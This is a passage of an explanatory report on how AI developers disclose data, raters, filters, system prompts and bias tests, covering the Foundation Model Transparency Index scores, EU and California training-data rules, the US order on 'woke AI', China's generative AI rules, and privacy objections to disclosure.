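With only five general questions about politics, society and religion, the test detected all 37 simulated changes to Grok 4's system prompt and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same. Daily use would require a stricter threshold than 5%, because an auditor who ran 30 independent tests at that threshold on an unchanged chatbot would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79).

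Even if the test correctly detected a change, it would not show what the company had changed. An instruction to write shorter answers could trigger the test as easily as an instruction to favour one party, so somebody would still have to read the answers to tell which kind of instruction was responsible.

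## What developers disclose and what the law requires them to disclose

When a chatbot's answers change, outsiders can measure the difference, but they usually depend on the developer to explain what it did and why. Researchers have designed standard documents for such explanations, and some companies now publish their models' instructions and test results. Several governments have added rules, some requiring developers to describe their choices and others dictating what developers must do.

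### What the documents cover

In 2018, the linguist Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, who had helped to classify bias in computer systems in the 1990s, proposed that the makers of a language dataset write a data statement for it. The statement describes the variety of language in the dataset and the people who spoke or wrote the text, labelled it and wrote the labelling instructions. If a toxicity dataset containing the alarm-clock joke had a data statement, readers could learn whether any of the raters spoke African American English, and whether the person who defined "toxic" did.

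Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in the same year. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers state who created it, for whom and who funded it, and how they cleaned and labelled the data. The details about clients and funders help readers trace an organisation's influence. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others introduced soon afterwards, describe a finished model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people.

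| Document | Information about people | Information about choices |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Speakers, raters and authors of the labelling instructions | Reasons for selecting the texts |
| Datasheet | Creators, funders and paid workers | Collection, cleaning and labelling |
| Model card | The developer, and the groups compared in tests | Intended uses, test results and known limits |
| Written principles | Sometimes the authors | Desired behaviour and the order of priorities |
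| System prompt | Usually none | Standing instructions |
| Political-bias report | Usually none | Topics, definition of bias and scoring method |
| AI positionality statement | Designers' assumptions and politics | Biases that remain in the system |

Written principles can include more about the people who design a system than a typical model card does. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, names its main authors and gives reasons for many of its rules. But a developer could complete every document in the table without recording who made a disputed decision or who objected to it.

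Gebru and colleagues discouraged developers from automating datasheets, because they wanted the people filling them in to reflect on their own decisions. Cambo and Gergle value datasheets and model cards for making such decisions visible, but point out that readers cannot easily tell from a list of decisions whose social position a model represents. For example, a designer may report a toxicity cut-off of 0.5 without knowing whose sense of toxicity it matches.

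The AI positionality statement is meant to fill this gap. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, Conti and Seele want programmers to state their assumptions and political biases, and so warn users about the biases that remain in a product. Social scientists already publish similar statements about themselves. Designers can disclose only the biases they recognise in themselves or detect in the system, and Harding's argument about shared assumptions suggests that they will miss some.

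Arzberger and colleagues propose collecting this information from raters instead. In their method, reflexive annotation, a rater adds a short explanation of how their position influenced the label. A rater might mark the alarm-clock joke as harmless and explain that they grew up with the dialect. The explanation connects the rater's background to a particular judgement, which a table of raters' ages and genders cannot do.

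### Companies' reports on political bias

In October 2025, OpenAI described the test behind its claim that GPT-5 was 30% less politically biased than earlier models. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The tested models showed the most bias on emotionally charged liberal prompts.

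Anthropic published a different test the following month. The test gave models 1,350 pairs of mirror-image requests on 150 topics, and a version of Claude judged whether both requests in a pair received equally helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions, so others could repeat the test with a different judge.

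A model can score high on this test and still give the kind of left-leaning answers that the *Washington Post* later found. For example, it can write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax when asked for each, but argue only for the tax when a user asks a neutral question about it. The company chooses both the definition of bias and the questions, and these choices affect the result.

*Position: Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it to different degrees. One way to do so, which Stray (2025) proposes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, is to favour answers that people on opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. If 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one answer, while 65% of each side approve of another, the second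 is more neutral by this definition. A company using this definition would still have to decide which groups count as opposing sides, and its report would be more useful if it named them.

### How much companies reveal

The most detailed scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the available points. The last column covers all 13 companies.

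| Subject | Anthropic | Google | IBM | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition, including labour | 25 | 33 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 31 |
| Data properties, such as size and languages | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Mitigations in the model | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 37 |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 67 |
| All 100 questions | 46 | 41 | 95 | 35 | 14 | 41 |

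Companies are much more open about how they want a model to behave than about the text it learned from. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties, so they did not disclose even the size of their training data or its mix of languages.

Labour has no separate score in this edition. Three of the 12 questions on data acquisition concern the people who produce data: where the human-made data come from, what instructions the workers received, and their working conditions. The last begins "how are laborers compensated, where are they located" and also covers labour protections. It does not cover the workers' gender, politics or native language, so a company could earn full marks without revealing whether any of its raters spoke a particular dialect. Even so, few companies earned many of these points. OpenAI earned one of the 12 data acquisition points, so it satisfied at most one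 of the three labour questions. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none.

Eight companies listed the mitigations they had applied after initial training, and five of those explained which risk each one was meant to reduce. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their mitigations worked, and no company released enough material for outsiders to repeat those tests. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how they organise the teams that build and release their models. For the other ten, outsiders could not even tell which department was responsible for a decision.

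The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but much of that fall may be due to changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made many of the others stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies included in both years averaged about 49 in 2025.

Companies became less cooperative in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the energy use and carbon emissions from training its model, but it did not do so in 2025.

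The index measures whether information is public, not whether it is true or whether the choices it describes were good. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's score of 100% for data therefore doesn't mean outsiders can rebuild every step.

Smaller developers often leave documents blank or do not write them. Weixin Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that only 44.2% of the models on the site had a card (cited in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

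Blankvoort and colleagues also assessed the training-data summaries that the European Union now requires. In January 2026 they found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points, separating transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) from usefulness (whether people could find and understand it).

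| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the official summary, so the low-scoring document may not have been an attempt to comply. Asked whether it had used public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

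A developer can also score high because it is required to report little. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, and the official form requires very few details about such data. Bria scored 100% in almost every section on data, although readers learn less about its sources than about SmolLM3's.

### Who uses the documents

There is more research on whether developers fill in these documents than on whether anyone reads them. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that the additions were moderately associated with more weekly downloads. Readers may have preferred models they understood better, or the fuller pages may have been easier to find.

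Business customers probably use some of the information. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about training data and safety tests. Selling mainly to businesses does not guarantee openness, since Amazon, one of those four companies, scored only 39.

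The clearest examples of people using developers' disclosures come from journalists and researchers. *New York Times* reporters could compare Grok's answers under different instructions because xAI had published its system prompts. Dodge and colleagues could measure what a word blocklist removed because Google had described how it built C4. But Buyl and colleagues had too little information of this kind about most of the models whose politics they compared.

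Some developers respond when researchers contact them about their disclosures. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the makers of the four official summaries, and the Apertus team said it would correct the problems in its next version. The index's researchers sent every company a draft of its scores, and the discussions that followed raised scores by an average of almost ten points.

However, disclosed information is of little use if nobody can find it. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. For each company, the agent found information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 questions, mostly about how people use a model after release. It added almost nothing on training data and the other resources used to build a model, and missed some of what the human team had found. Wan and colleagues think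 this is because finding such information usually requires reading a few documents closely.

### Rules that reveal choices

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were on the market before that date. They must use a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

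The form requires developers to name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type. A developer that uses ten trillion tokens of public text must name only the collections larger than 300 billion tokens, so a billion-token collection of dialect writing could remain unnamed. Developers that copied websites themselves must list the 10% of domain names from which they took the most content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

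Raters appear on the form only under "other sources of data", where a developer describes in prose the datasets labelled by people it commissioned. The form does not require the developer to state the raters' number, location or background.

Developers have to disclose even less about filters. They must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but under the form such measures "do not include data selection practices". The classifier that selects educational pages, which seemed most likely to remove the alarm-clock joke, is therefore exempt. This exemption fits poorly with one of the Commission's stated aims, to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its training data is.

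The Commission explains these gaps as a compromise to protect trade secrets. Supporters of the rule can argue that a modest summary from every developer is better than a detailed one from a few volunteers. But copyright holders, whom the rule most obviously serves, are also dissatisfied. Rettighedsalliancen's *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force*, from a Danish rights-holders' organisation, complains that the form provides too little information to enforce copyright and that OpenAI had published no summary for GPT-5. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that developers need not explain how they filtered out works whose owners had refused permission.

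Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a date lawmakers kept despite industry requests for more time, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market.

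The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal disagreements inside companies that no standard form covers. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). These early steps concern copyright, security and safety, not whose language or opinions a model represents.

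California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that companies offer to Californians, including systems released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets that names the sources or owners, describes the kinds of data and labels, and states whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. They must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why.

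California's law therefore requires developers to disclose something about filters, which the EU form does not. But the law does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be, and it sets no penalty of its own. A developer might comply by writing that it removed low-quality text to improve performance. Readers would learn that a filter existed, but not that it favoured Wikipedia's style or how it affected text in dialect.

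### Rules that dictate choices

The US executive order on "woke AI" of July 2025 sets a standard for the answers given by language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers, and cites pictures that changed the race or sex of historical figures, like those Gemini produced in 2024.

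The order also relies on disclosure. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can therefore show that it complies by revealing its system prompt, written principles or test results. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain at least an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can request more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. The vendor gives these documents to the agency and does not have to publish them.

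Supporters argue that a government may decide what it buys, and that officials should not depend on a tool with a hidden political slant. Companies that don't want government contracts can ignore the order. Critics object that the order is not neutral because it names one side's ideas as its chief example of ideology, and that officials could use its vague standard against companies they dislike. The order could also affect ordinary users, because a vendor may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate government version.

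China's 2023 rules for generative AI go further and apply to services for the Chinese public, whoever buys them. They require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to take steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits, and they ban content that incites people to overthrow the government. Companies must also write clear labelling rules, train their raters and check samples of the raters' work.

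A technical standard published in 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers should not use a source of text if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of sampled questions on subjects it must avoid, and refuse no more than 5% on subjects it should discuss. The Apertus team also used a 5% figure in its toxicity filter, but chose it itself.

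Some of the Chinese rules have aims that many critics of AI bias share, such as preventing discrimination and limiting needless refusals. The main objection is that the same rules let the government decide which political facts people may learn. Developers report to regulators, but the public has no general right to see the test questions or the list of forbidden subjects. A user whose chatbot refuses to discuss a dissident cannot look up the instruction that caused the refusal.

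| Rule | What developers must reveal | What it requires of a model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Main data sources, to the public | Nothing |
| California's AB 2013 | Data sources and the purpose of cleaning, to the public | Nothing |
| US order on "woke AI" | Policies and model documents, to federal buyers | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| China's generative AI rules | Data and test results, to regulators | Limits on political content, and no discrimination |

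Rules that dictate a model's answers have an organisational effect, because designers must follow them whatever their own views. Disclosure requirements can also change design choices, if a company drops a practice it would be embarrassed to describe. Outsiders trying to explain a model's output would benefit most from having both a government's published demand and a published record of how each company responded.

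### An open model and a closed one

Comparing Apertus and Claude shows how much an outsider can learn from the existing documents. Apertus is fully open, like Olmo 3, and has the highest-scoring EU summary. For Claude, the comparison mainly uses the index's assessment of Claude 4, released in 2025, and Anthropic may have disclosed more or less about later versions.

| Can an outsider find... | Apertus | Claude 4 |
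|---|---|---|
| The filter rules? | Yes, with the cut-offs, code and data | No |
| The raters' backgrounds? | No; another developer's reward model supplied most scores | No; Anthropic hired raters through outside platforms |
| The written principles? | Yes, a charter with 11 articles | Yes, a constitution |
| The system prompt? | Yes, but anyone who runs the model can replace it | Yes, for at least one product |
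| The harms tested? | Yes, and outsiders can repeat the tests | Yes, but outsiders cannot fully repeat the tests |
| The harms left out? | Only by comparing the tests with other lists of harms | Only by comparing the tests with other lists of harms |

Anthropic earned at most three of the index's 34 points for the resources behind its model, and it earned three for data acquisition. It therefore earned none on the questions that would cover Claude's filters, which are about how Anthropic processes data, what each step is for and how it carries the step out.

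The principles behind Apertus and Claude are equally public, but outsiders can do more with those of Apertus. A researcher could change one article of the Swiss charter, regrade the training answers and train another copy from the same starting point. Users can compare Claude's answers with its constitution, but they cannot test how Claude would answer if Anthropic had written a clause differently.

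Apertus's developers were open about everything they did, but this has not made the model's raters easier to trace. The team used another developer's reward model, so it could not have recorded those raters' backgrounds itself. As more developers train on other models' judgements, the original human judgements become harder to trace, and each developer can truthfully report that it hired few raters or none.

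Neither developer publishes a list of harms that it considered and decided not to test. A reader can see that a report has no test for caste bias, but not whether the designers never thought of it, lacked the data or judged it less urgent than other problems. One more line in a model card, naming the most serious harm the team left untested and why, would help readers tell which reason applies.

### Objections to disclosure

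Companies say that publishing their methods would help competitors. When xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, it argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. The argument is strongest for data filters and mixtures, which can take many expensive experiments to get right. Wan and colleagues add that developers facing copyright lawsuits have a reason to say little about their data.

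IBM's near-perfect score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM may have less to lose than a company with a leading model. Some of the ten companies that declined to take part in the index or did not reply gave reasons other than trade secrets. One said its staff were too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

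A developer could also disclose a filter's effects without revealing how it works. For example, it could report that the filter kept 30% of pages in mainstream English and 10% of pages in African American English. Speakers of African American English could then see how much writing in their dialect the filter keeps, without competitors learning much about how to build it. Developers could give regulators or approved auditors the details in confidence, though the public would then have to trust those reviewers to look for the right problems.

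A second set of objections concerns privacy. HH, the older preference dataset, had 115 raters. If a developer published each rater's gender in two categories, age in five, ethnicity in five and education in four, there would be 200 possible combinations. If raters were spread evenly across them, the chance that a particular rater shared a combination with nobody else would be

(1 − 1/200)¹¹⁴ ≈ 0.56

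More than half of the raters would be unique, so a colleague might recognise them and look up how they had judged sexual or political material. Publishing only group totals avoids most of this risk. Anthropic did this in 2022 for workers who had tried to make its early models misbehave. But readers cannot tell from totals alone whether groups judged the same answers differently. To show this, a developer could publish each group's average rating and leave out groups with fewer than, say, ten people.

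Designers have a privacy interest too. An engineer who declared unpopular political views in a positionality statement might face harassment, or pressure from an employer to write something bland. Readers might also dismiss a sound safety rule because they disliked its author's politics. These risks are a reason for disclosures to describe teams rather than individuals, and to focus on the senior people who approve the rules.

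Statements can also become a formality. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas reviewed positionality statements in papers at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, and their title, *Disclosure without Engagement*, sums up their complaint. A developer could write that its team is diverse and aware of its biases without changing or explaining a single decision. Such a statement might even do harm by making the company look more accountable than it is.

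Empty answers would be easier to spot if developers were asked about their decisions rather than their identities. A user learns almost nothing about a toxicity filter from "Our team comes from 12 countries." A more useful disclosure would be "Nobody who labelled these posts speaks African American English, so we asked 20 speakers to check 500 of them, and they reversed 60 labels," because others can test the number of reversals. Cambo and Gergle's method of comparing designers' labels with a model's offers a further check, since it can let readers see when a team says it tolerates rude jokes but its classifier removes them.
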